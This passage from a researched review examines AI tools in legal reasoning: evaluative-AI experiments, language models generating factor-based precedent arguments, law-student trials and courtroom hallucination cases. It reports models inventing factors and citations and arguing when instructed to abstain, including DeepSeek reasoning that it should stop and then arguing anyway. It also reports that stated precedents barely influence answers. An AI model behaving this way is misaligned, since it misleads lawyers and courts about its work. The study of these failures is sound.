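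Miller calls the other design evaluative AI. The tool may narrow the options to a manageable number, but the person chooses which to examine. In the hedge case, a judge inclined to dismiss the appeal could ask to see the precedents for and against dismissal, then do the same for allowing the appeal. A conventional tool that recommended dismissal and explained why would give her only the reasons for it, which is little help if she disagrees.

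The proposal rests on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to reduce the options to a few, and good decision-makers then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation interrupts this by fixing attention on one answer. Miller thinks evaluative AI suits infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person is accountable and has time to explore. A trade secret trial fits that description well, but a long list of traffic appeals, where a court would be tempted to use suggested outcomes, does not.

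The audience's preference for Prudence is also weak evidence that people would use such a tool well. Miller himself cites an experiment on designs that make people think before they see or accept advice. These designs slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

### Does withholding the recommendation help?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A statistical model had predicted each house's price, and the researchers chose the houses so that half the predictions were wrong. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The last column gives a score that rewards people for being confident only when they are right. Lower scores are better.

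| What participants saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when the model was right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on every option avoided many of the model's mistakes but also rejected some of its good answers. All three groups took about 18 minutes. Hiding the prediction without showing the alternatives worked badly, because people could not tell what the evidence supported.

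But the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong, and few courts would buy one that was wrong half the time. If people behaved as they did in this experiment but the model was wrong in 10% of cases, the group with the prediction would make about 23 errors per 100 houses and the group with all the evidence about 27. On the same assumption, the group with the prediction would make fewer errors whenever the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

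Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. In a follow-up where participants explained their choices, the evidence about one house pointed clearly to a medium price, but the correct answer was high. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

An experiment by a researcher outside Miller's group found no benefit from evaluative AI. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation, and others saw evidence with or without a recommendation. Participants in the evaluative AI group could press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

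The experiment measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The evaluative AI group had the worst average, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people who worked alone and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people's estimates less accurate.

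Of the 91 people who were given evidence but no recommendation, only 57 (63%) opened the evidence every time. The group also seems to have thought less about the individuals than people without any tool did. When asked afterwards how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 among people without a tool. The groups that saw a recommendation showed a similar drop.

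A recommendation may affect decisions even when accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Simulated AI help was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured how much evidence people required before they said yes, using a quantity from signal detection theory:

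c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepted, F is the share of false themes that the person accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who says yes more readily raises both H and F, which lowers c. Two people can be equally accurate overall while one accepts more false themes and the other misses more real ones. In a criminal court, the first error would correspond to convicting more innocent people and the second to acquitting more guilty ones.

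Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But compared with people who had no help, those who saw a recommendation had a c lower by 0.19, and adding an explanation increased the shift to 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation shifted by 0.09, not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also took longer, 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about such puzzles shifted just as much as those who knew less. Benk and Miller write that experts are as susceptible as novices, but all their participants were laypeople.

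### What the experiments can show about HYPO

HYPO has much in common with evaluative AI because it prints the arguments for each side and the precedents behind them. The three experiments partly support this design. In two of them, people who saw evidence without a recommendation were less inclined to accept a wrong answer or lowered their standards less.

One group in Benk and Miller's experiment received a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. Their c fell by 0.21, about as much as if they had seen the recommendation alone. If lawyers react the same way, the arguments for the other side will not fully offset HYPO's summary of which side has the stronger argument, and HYPO would do better to print that summary last or leave it out.

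None of the three experiments involved legal work. The participants were laypeople answering questions that had a correct answer, and they did not have to give reasons to a losing party or face an opponent. They also saw evidence without counterarguments, such as a chart showing that a house's age counts against a high price, whereas HYPO follows each precedent with the other side's attempt to distinguish it. Seeing both sides might make weak evidence easier to spot, or a busy judge might skip the exchange because it adds reading. The experiments tested neither possibility.

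*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare experiment on a legal task, in which 48 laypeople decided whether to grant parole, alone and with AI recommendations. Warnings about possible ethnic bias in the AI made their decisions fairer than when they worked alone. But the AI's help always included a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how help without one would affect decisions.

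A lawyer already knows which outcome she will argue for, so she needs HYPO mainly to find the other side's precedents. The risk is that she will not read them. An early hint about the winner could influence a judge more than a lawyer. To test HYPO's design on judges, researchers would have to give every judge the same precedents for both parties, name a likely winner to only half the judges, and include disputes in which the named winner ought to lose.

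## Language models that write HYPO-style arguments

HYPO and CATO could argue only from cases that someone had coded by hand, which kept their collections small. A language model can read a court's opinion without this coding. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) calls programs built on hand-coded legal knowledge "passé", although he spent decades building them. He thinks their argument schemes, the templates for moves such as distinguishing a precedent, may still be useful as instructions for language models.

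Researchers have combined language models with HYPO-style reasoning in several ways. A language model can identify the factors in a case, or write a three-ply argument from a given list of factors. Another program can then check the argument against the list.

### Finding factors in a text

Pitt Law's list of publications for Ashley's group begins with work on programs that identify known factors, many of them about whether the police had reasonable suspicion. By 2024 the group was using language models to discover factors, and in 2025 it generated arguments from factors after a program had estimated their strength. Estimating strength addresses Bench-Capon and Atkinson's complaint that CATO treats matters of degree as simply present or absent.

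*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) reports how well language models did a related task on real judgments. It describes a program for a rule of Dutch insolvency law that lets the person managing a bankrupt's estate undo a transaction that harmed the creditors. Before the program could search earlier judgments, a language model had to label each one by whether the court had ruled on three questions: whether the debtor acted voluntarily, whether the creditors lost out, and who knew that they would. One of the researchers labelled 100 judgments by hand for comparison. Mistral Medium 3.5 found 94% of the rulings, and 80% of its labels were correct. GPT-5.4 found 88%, and 93% of its labels were correct. The team chose Mistral, partly because missing a relevant case is worse for a lawyer than reading an irrelevant one.

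These labels record only that a court dealt with a question. Assigning a factor is probably harder, because the model must also identify what the court found.

A model might also identify a factor from its usual vocabulary rather than from the facts described. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B). They used other models to write thousands of short passages, each expressing a particular factor, and to label them. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. They trained a simple classifier on the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a passage. For every factor in all three models, the classifier almost perfectly separated passages with the factor from passages without it.

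However, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect. The experiment therefore shows that the models contain information about the factors, but not that they represent the legal idea separately from the words that usually express it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same internal feature was the best indicator both that information *could* be reverse-engineered (F16) and that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it (F25). A lawyer must distinguish these two factors, because only F25 describes how the defendant got the information. Zhang and Ashley have not yet tested whether the models' answers depend on these features, or whether the method works on full court opinions.

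### From a list of factors to a checked argument

Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested whether models keep to the factors they are given when they write three-ply arguments. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A program makes up a current case and two precedents. Each is a list of about 12 CATO factors, and each precedent has a winner.
2. The model being tested receives the lists, some background on trade secret law, the argument scheme, and an instruction to stop if the cases have no factors in common.
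3. The model writes a three-ply argument in which each side cites one of the precedents.
4. A separate model, GPT-4.1, reads the argument and lists the factors it attributes to each case.
5. The pipeline compares those lists with the originals and calculates the scores.

Suppose a model argues for Tony Mason, the inventor of Lynchburg Lemonade, and writes: "As in *Boeing*, the plaintiff took security measures, the defendant knew the information was confidential, and the product was unique." All three statements are true of Mason, so the sentence looks sound. The check extracts what it asserts about *Boeing*, namely F6, F21 and F15, and removes everything on *Boeing*'s list:

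{F6, F15, F21} − {F1, F4, F6, F10, F12, F14, F21} = {F15}

F15, the unique product, is left over, so the program flags it. The false claim also takes the place of a better argument, that Boeing won without a unique product. The example is invented, but GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in the experiment when it attributed F21 to a precedent that lacked it.

The subtraction is exact, but GPT-4.1 must first identify which factors the prose attributes to which case, and it can misread a sentence. In spot checks, the researchers found it highly accurate.

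The check also cannot detect whether a correctly attributed factor helps the side that cites it. It would therefore not catch an argument that cites Mason's unique product on behalf of the distillery, a mistake that CATO corrected in its students. The 2026 position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* makes a similar point about citations.

According to that paper, checking that a cited source exists is not enough, because a real source may not support the claim it is cited for.

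### How well the models kept to the facts

The researchers tested eight models in May 2025. The table shows the results for ordinary disputes, in which each side had a usable precedent, and for 30 disputes in which neither precedent shared a factor with the current case.

| Model | Accuracy | Listed factors used | Stopped when no argument was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85% | 26 of 30 |
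| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54% | 15 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 78% | 1 of 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 65% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 91.7% | 61% | 17 of 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 91.4% | 73% | 7 of 30 |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. The formula is

accuracy = 1 − (false factors ÷ factors listed in the three cases)

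With about 36 listed factors, 97% accuracy means roughly one false factor per argument. GPT-4o made about one such error in every eight arguments. When the researchers swapped the order of the precedents, so the model had to work out which one helped which side, its accuracy fell to 97.4%, or about one error per argument.

Dividing by the number of listed factors also favours a model that writes little. GPT-4o-mini mentioned fewer than half of the listed factors, and about one in 15 of the factors it did mention was false.

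The measure of factors used has the opposite fault, because a good argument need not mention every factor, especially not those that help the other side. Some omissions did weaken the arguments, however. In one argument for a plaintiff, Llama 3 8B left out a shared factor that favored the plaintiff, namely that a former employee had brought product information to the defendant.

All these disputes were synthetic, and their cases had about twice as many factors as Mason's or *Boeing*. Real cases might therefore be easier in that respect, but a person or program would first have to extract the factors from the text.

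### Knowing when there is no argument

When HYPO had no precedent for Crown to cite in reply, it printed "None." A language model has to be told to do this, and most of the models in the experiment produced an argument even when told to stop. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, but then produced an argument claiming two shared factors. The three models that never stopped averaged four or five false factors per argument. Such an argument may harm a lawyer in a hurry more than a blank page would, because it suggests that a weak position has support.

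Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried having another language model do the checking. In their system, a "Factor Analyst" compares each ply with the listed factors and can stop the system. An "Argument Polisher" then improves the style and suggests revisions, and the analyst checks any revised version. Zhang and Ashley tested four models on 90 disputes of each kind, with about five factors per case. In the "mismatched" disputes, each party was supposed to cite a precedent that the other side had won.

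| Model | Stopped: mismatched precedents | Stopped: no shared factors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 92% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 88% |

Without the analyst, the same models rarely abstained (at most 18% of the time), even when the prompt told them to do so if an argument had no basis. Adding the analyst clearly improved this, and the system still used 89% to 97% of the listed factors when an argument was available.

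An ordinary program can easily check whether two short lists have anything in common, and it would get every case right. GPT-4o with an analyst got 13% right. HYPO could not make this mistake because it never retrieved unrelated precedents. There is little reason to use a language model for a check that can be done exactly.

Working alone, GPT-4o stopped in 87% of the disputes with no shared factors in the first experiment and in no such disputes in the second. The experiments used different prompts and different numbers of factors, so the results depend heavily on the set-up and neither figure is a general measure of the model's ability.

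### Judging whether a distinction matters

A lawyer also has to know which differences between two cases are worth raising. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) used CATO's factor hierarchy to test whether language models can identify these differences. In the study, a distinction is significant if the lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent cannot downplay it.

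In their example, a company that took no security measures (F19) sues a former employee. He knew the information was confidential (F21), but the company had waived confidentiality (F23). The defendant cites a precedent in which F19 was the only factor and the plaintiff lost. The company can distinguish the precedent by citing F21, which shows that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. This distinction is significant because nothing in the precedent supported that conclusion. The company cannot use F23 to distinguish the precedent, because the waiver weakens its own case.

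The models had three tasks of increasing difficulty: list the distinctions, assess one of them, and find all the significant ones. Each task had 253 problems, with four factors per case, and a conventional program computed the correct answers from formal rules.

| Model | Assessed one distinction correctly | Found exactly the significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
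| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 30% | 0% |

Every model listed the distinctions perfectly, a task that law students often get wrong. The models began to have difficulty when the task involved the hierarchy. In one problem, gpt-oss-120b treated identical products (F18) as a significant distinction because it overlooked another factor in the precedent that supported the same legal issue, the use of invasive techniques (F22).

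Scores in the last column are lower partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a model had to assess four distinctions and got each right 79% of the time, it would get all four right only 39% of the time, close to Qwen's 34%. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 72%, far above its actual 23%. Strict marking therefore does not explain GPT-5's result, unless the distinctions in the last task were much harder.

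The title refers to the finding that models usually produced more reasoning text when they were wrong. GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (words or parts of words) for its wrong assessments of single distinctions and 3,081 for its correct ones. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since hard problems would lead to both. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern, and Qwen did far better with reasoning than without it.

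The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5, was released in August 2025. There seem to be no published results on the same tests for models released in 2026, so the figures describe the 2025 models and are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

### Past cases that nobody has coded

All these experiments started from lists of factors. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, left the past cases as ordinary text and listed factors only for the new one. A separate language model agent reads each past case and checks whether the new case's factors cover the situation in the text. If they do, the agent identifies which of those factors the past case contains. A symbolic program then works out the result from the past cases whose factors are all present in the new case. A more specific case can defeat a more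 general one with the opposite outcome.

They used credit card applications, not legal disputes. Suppose an applicant has a limited credit history but a good relationship with the bank. The bank rejected an earlier applicant with a limited history. It approved another with a limited history and a low income but a long, stable record of employment. Only the rejection counts, because the new applicant does not have all the characteristics of the approved applicant, so the program recommends rejection.

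The good relationship makes no difference, because no past case includes it. Under Horty's test, the relationship would distinguish the new case from the earlier rejection and leave the bank free to approve. People can check a symbolic step line by line, but someone still has to choose its rules, and in this example the choice changes the answer.

The researchers compared their system with a single prompt containing all the cases. Their system did better only when the new case had many factors. They measured success by agreement with the symbolic method on correctly coded cases, so the experiment does not show whether either approach reaches decisions that a bank or a court would consider right.

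### Hybrids or a strong model alone

The main argument for a hybrid is that a person can check it one step at a time. In the Dutch insolvency program, people wrote the legal rule as computer code, and language models supply the answers it needs. For example, a director might sell the company car to himself a few months before the company goes bankrupt and set the price against a loan he says he made to the company. One model extracts the dates, and others search past judgments and answer questions such as whether the sale was voluntary. The code then calculates whether the sale fell within the year before the bankruptcy, a period in which the law presumes in certain cases that the parties knew the sale would harm creditors. A lawyer who disagrees with the result can see which answer produced it and read the judgments behind that answer.

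Boven and colleagues tested the program on ten cases with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. It handled most of the requirements reasonably well but had trouble with what the parties knew, which depends on eight yes-or-no answers. Retrieving more judgments had no clear effect on the scores, although ten cases are too few to rule out an effect on accuracy. The retrieved cases were useful mainly because they gave the user something to check.

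A model working alone can also write out its reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 30 questions each about earlier decisions. Swapping the named precedent changed the answer in at most 22% of the usable cases, and never for Qwen3-8B. So a lawyer who checked the cited precedent would be checking something that had little influence on the answer. The result may not hold for larger models.

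The argument for using a strong model alone is that it covers more law and may be more accurate. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, reviewed earlier results and found that reasoning models working alone had the highest accuracy.

*Reasoners or Translators?* describes systems with a symbolic part as easier to interpret and verify, but they did not clearly outperform language models alone. A language model alone also needs no list of factors for each new field. *ArgAssist* (2026), for example, generates arguments for both sides of insurance disputes and strengthens them with statutes and earlier cases. Adding these sources brought the arguments closer to those the parties had made in court. Its developers mention legal factors only as something to add later.

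Formal rules can also be too strict. *Know Your Limits*, a study of contracts, found that many legally sound conclusions do not follow formally unless someone adds assumptions the text doesn't state. A factor check has the same problem with facts not on its list. For example, a check based on HYPO's dimensions could not have confirmed that Kawneer developed its product independently.

A hybrid can also carry forward a mistake from the first step. If a model reads the Motorola dispute and records the large bonuses as a bribe (F2), every later argument mentioning the bribe will match the list and pass the check. The students who used CATO found the problem by going back to the facts. A hybrid makes that easier, because a lawyer can check a dozen factors against an opinion faster than she can test every sentence of an argument, but she still has to read the opinion.

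The better approach depends on the field. For trade secrets, where the factors already exist, a program can compare the lists with very little computation, so it makes sense to use one however good the language model is. In a field whose factors nobody has coded, a strong model may be the only practical choice, and the lawyer then has to check its claims against the cases.

There seems to be no published test of any of these systems with practising lawyers as users. An insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar helped develop the Dutch program, and people evaluated the arguments in a pilot study for the Pittsburgh experiments. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with experts' judgments of argument quality to future work. The experiments count the false factors in an argument, but nobody has measured how often a lawyer reading it would notice them.

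## Legal research assistants tested on law students and used by lawyers

There is better evidence on how people use general legal research and drafting tools than on how they use HYPO-style argument generators. In two American trials, law students used the general tools and were graded on their work. In court decisions, judges have found that hundreds of lawyers relied on material that a language model had invented or misdescribed.

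### Vincent AI, o1-preview and no AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared work done without AI to the work of law students who used either Vincent AI or OpenAI's o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal research assistant that searches legal sources before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. o1-preview is a general-purpose reasoning model from 2024 that plans an answer before writing it.

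The published trial had 137 students, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now owns Vincent. A March 2025 draft reported 127. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the six tasks, which resembled a junior lawyer's work: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a motion to consolidate, a letter about whether a noncompete clause was enforceable, and a nondisclosure agreement. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, assigned at random. The graders did not know whether a student had used Vincent, o1-preview or no AI for a task.

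In the published results, both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The draft has separate figures for each tool, which Law360 and LawSites (2025) report:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the four tasks that improved | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
| Time saved, on five tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
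| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

A student who finished work in 37% less time would do 59% more work per hour. The larger productivity gains must therefore reflect better work as well as faster work. Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement.

The students' work became clearer and better organised, but not consistently more accurate. Vincent reduced accuracy on one task. o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to analyse a single document, the complaint they had been given. It also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks.

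Hallucinations are false statements or invented sources that a language model presents as fact, though people can make such errors too. The 127 students did two tasks in each condition, and their work contained about one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview, one per 64 without AI and one per 85 with Vincent. The last two rates are based on four and three errors, too few to show that Vincent made students more careful. The counts also cover only the work students handed in, not the number of errors they noticed and removed, which would be the best evidence of control.

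The results were better than in an earlier trial with GPT-4. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found large gains in speed but only slight and uneven gains in quality. Students in the newer trial thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent for quality, which was roughly the opposite of the results. A lawyer with the same impression might check Vincent's analysis too little.

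### Using AI first and then losing it

Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, then tested whether early use of AI weakens a student's own reasoning. They expected that it would. They published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the design. About 100 second- and third-year students worked through four stages:

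1. They had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo summarising the law. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the law to a client's problem in a second memo. They could consult their first memo but could not use AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

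The subject was servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind an object's later owners. The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources, ask for a summary, check it against the originals and ask follow-up questions.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students with AI did 50% to 70% better on the first memo and finished sooner. They also did better on the second memo, when nobody had AI. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage on the second memo disappeared once the researchers took the quality of the first into account. He concludes that Gemini had helped students understand the law, and that they kept this understanding without the tool.

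The AI group's gain may also have come from better notes, because its students lost access to Gemini but kept the memo they had written with it. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes. Early use of AI did not reduce comprehension on those questions, but the clear gain came on the memo. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that early use did no harm than that it improved reasoning.

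A reader of *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the material. Schwarcz replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages and that these students used 69 minutes on average. He takes this as a sign that they had enough time, but an average so close to the limit could also mean many would have used more.

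In the final stage, students revised memos with Gemini. Weaker memos improved, while stronger ones tended to get slightly worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made careful wording less precise. Chance may also have contributed, because memos that score unusually high or low by luck tend to score closer to the average when a new version is graded. Nobody revised without AI, so the trial cannot separate this effect from Gemini's.

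### Who should form a view first?

These results seem to conflict with Agudo and colleagues' Spanish experiment, in which people did better if they judged the case before they saw the advice. But that advice was a wrong verdict, whereas the Minnesota students received an apparently good summary of the law, along with the 12 pages they needed to check it. Nobody planted an error in Gemini's summary to see whether students would carry it into their second memo.

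Forming a view first did not fully protect people in either experiment. By the final stage of the Minnesota trial, every student had worked out an answer alone, but some of the best students still made their answers worse by using the tool.

Whether a lawyer is safer using an AI tool before or after doing her own work probably depends on the task. She can let it summarise a short set of documents first if she then reads them. She is better off applying the law to her client's facts alone, since no source contains the answer. If she then asks the tool to revise her draft, she should compare the two versions when she has time to reject changes. Schwarcz similarly advises lawyers to use AI for narrow tasks whose results they can evaluate, and not when they are tired. He still bars his first-year students from using it, because nobody has measured its long-term effect on their skills.

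### How often research tools are wrong

The students in the Minnesota trial had all the relevant sources, but in ordinary research the tool has to find them. Companies have advertised retrieval as a cure for invented citations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and other Stanford researchers tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4. The questions were difficult, so the rates may not apply to routine searches.

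Both companies have since released new products, Protégé and CoCounsel Legal. Vaquill, a competitor that sells legal data, found no independent repeat of the Stanford test on either product. The testing company Vals AI has compared several legal tools with a control group of lawyers. Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel was one of the tools, but Vaquill reports that Lexis withdrew from Vals AI's 2025 benchmark and that Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, declined to take part. A law firm choosing between the current research tools therefore has little independent evidence about their error rates.

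Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested a general chatbot by giving 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model and checking more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no case or to a case with a different name. The rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5 and fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. There seem to be no results on the same requests for models released in 2026.

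Even a low hallucination rate matters in a long document. If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-4o's rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and Liu and colleagues found that they cited less familiar ones, which a lawyer has to look up because she can't recognise them from memory as she might a landmark case.

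### Invented cases and misused cases

An invented case is fairly easy to catch, because a search for the citation finds nothing or finds a different case. The same search does not catch a real case that fails to support the claim it is cited for.

Suppose a customer's lawyer cites the hour-old spill case, from the shop dispute, to show that an owner is liable for an old spill even if he put up a warning sign. The case exists, the spill was old and the customer won. But that shop had no sign, so the court didn't decide whether a sign would have made a difference. To notice the problem, someone has to read the judgment and work out what the court had to decide.

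The Stanford researchers found a similar error, which LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* recounts. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. A lawyer who skimmed that decision would have found the rule discussed there, but would have had to read on to learn that the court had rejected it. Whether a case supports a claim can also depend on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings, as *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* points out.

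Retrieval does not rule out such errors, and it may even lead a model to use the closest match when the right case is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with 5,314 excerpts from American judgments. Each excerpt cited a case but left out the description of what that case had decided, and the model had to choose it from a list. For 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the right description in the list with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still chose a description for 38% to 86% of those excerpts.

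Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, made the mistake 30% of the time. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the excerpts where the right description was on the list, compared with less than 8% for each of the six language models. That trade-off may suit a lawyer, because an unnecessary "none" means she has to do a search, while a wrong citation can end up in court. All six language models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better.

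Software can also check a finished brief. Liu and colleagues put errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using legal databases. It reliably detected cases that did not exist. It found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented cases, but only 53% of the wrong page references.

It also raised many false alarms. Overall it found 84.4% of the errors (its recall, R) and had an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines recall with precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct:

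F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six alarms in ten were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. In a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false, and a lawyer might start ignoring them.

### What happens in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

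Vaquill (2026) analysed a slightly earlier version of the database, with 1,492 American entries. People without a lawyer account for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. Some entries record only a warning, and the database cannot include errors that nobody noticed.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to oppose the airline's request to dismiss the claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations.

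When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained further false citations. Asking the same model for the full text could not verify the citations, because it could generate a fake opinion as easily as a fake citation.

In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge named on a false opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had avoided finding out the truth and then misled the court.

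Specialist tools have led to similar problems. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the court warned that tools from trusted providers still carry a risk of error. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, cost the lawyers involved more than $110,000. Someone had deleted the false cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

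### Does a duty to verify work?

American lawyers were already responsible for what they sign before any of these cases, but proposals in some states would make the duty more explicit. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A proposed rule in Texas would have anyone who signs a filing confirm that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A duty to check that cases exist does little to prevent their misuse unless lawyers must also read them.

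The number of cases involving false citations has kept rising despite sanctions, and some judges have written that lighter penalties did not deter lawyers. But far more lawyers use these tools than in 2023, and nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI contain no errors, so the share with false citations could have fallen while the total rose. A better test would randomly sample filings from a state before and after it adopted a rule, and compare them with filings from a state that did not adopt one.

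Green objects that human oversight can shift blame onto the person using a flawed tool, and this objection has some force here. Lawyers often tell courts that they had no time to check. But a lawyer can read the cases she cites, and it is reasonable to hold her responsible for doing so if her firm gives her the time and a subscription to a reliable database. People without lawyers often have no such subscription and don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

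When the person filing a brief does not check the cases it cites, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to search for cases that may not exist. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that this wastes the time and money of both the court and the other side.

Checking also uses up some of the time that a tool saves. In an invented example, a brief with 20 citations would take four hours without AI, and a tool saves 30% of that, or 72 minutes. Confirming that each case exists, at one minute per case, would take 20 minutes. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the point, at four minutes per case, would take 80 minutes, which is more than the tool saved. There seems to be no published measurement of how long lawyers need to check a brief properly. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve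 Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), Schwarcz accepts that correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, but he thinks newer tools are changing this.

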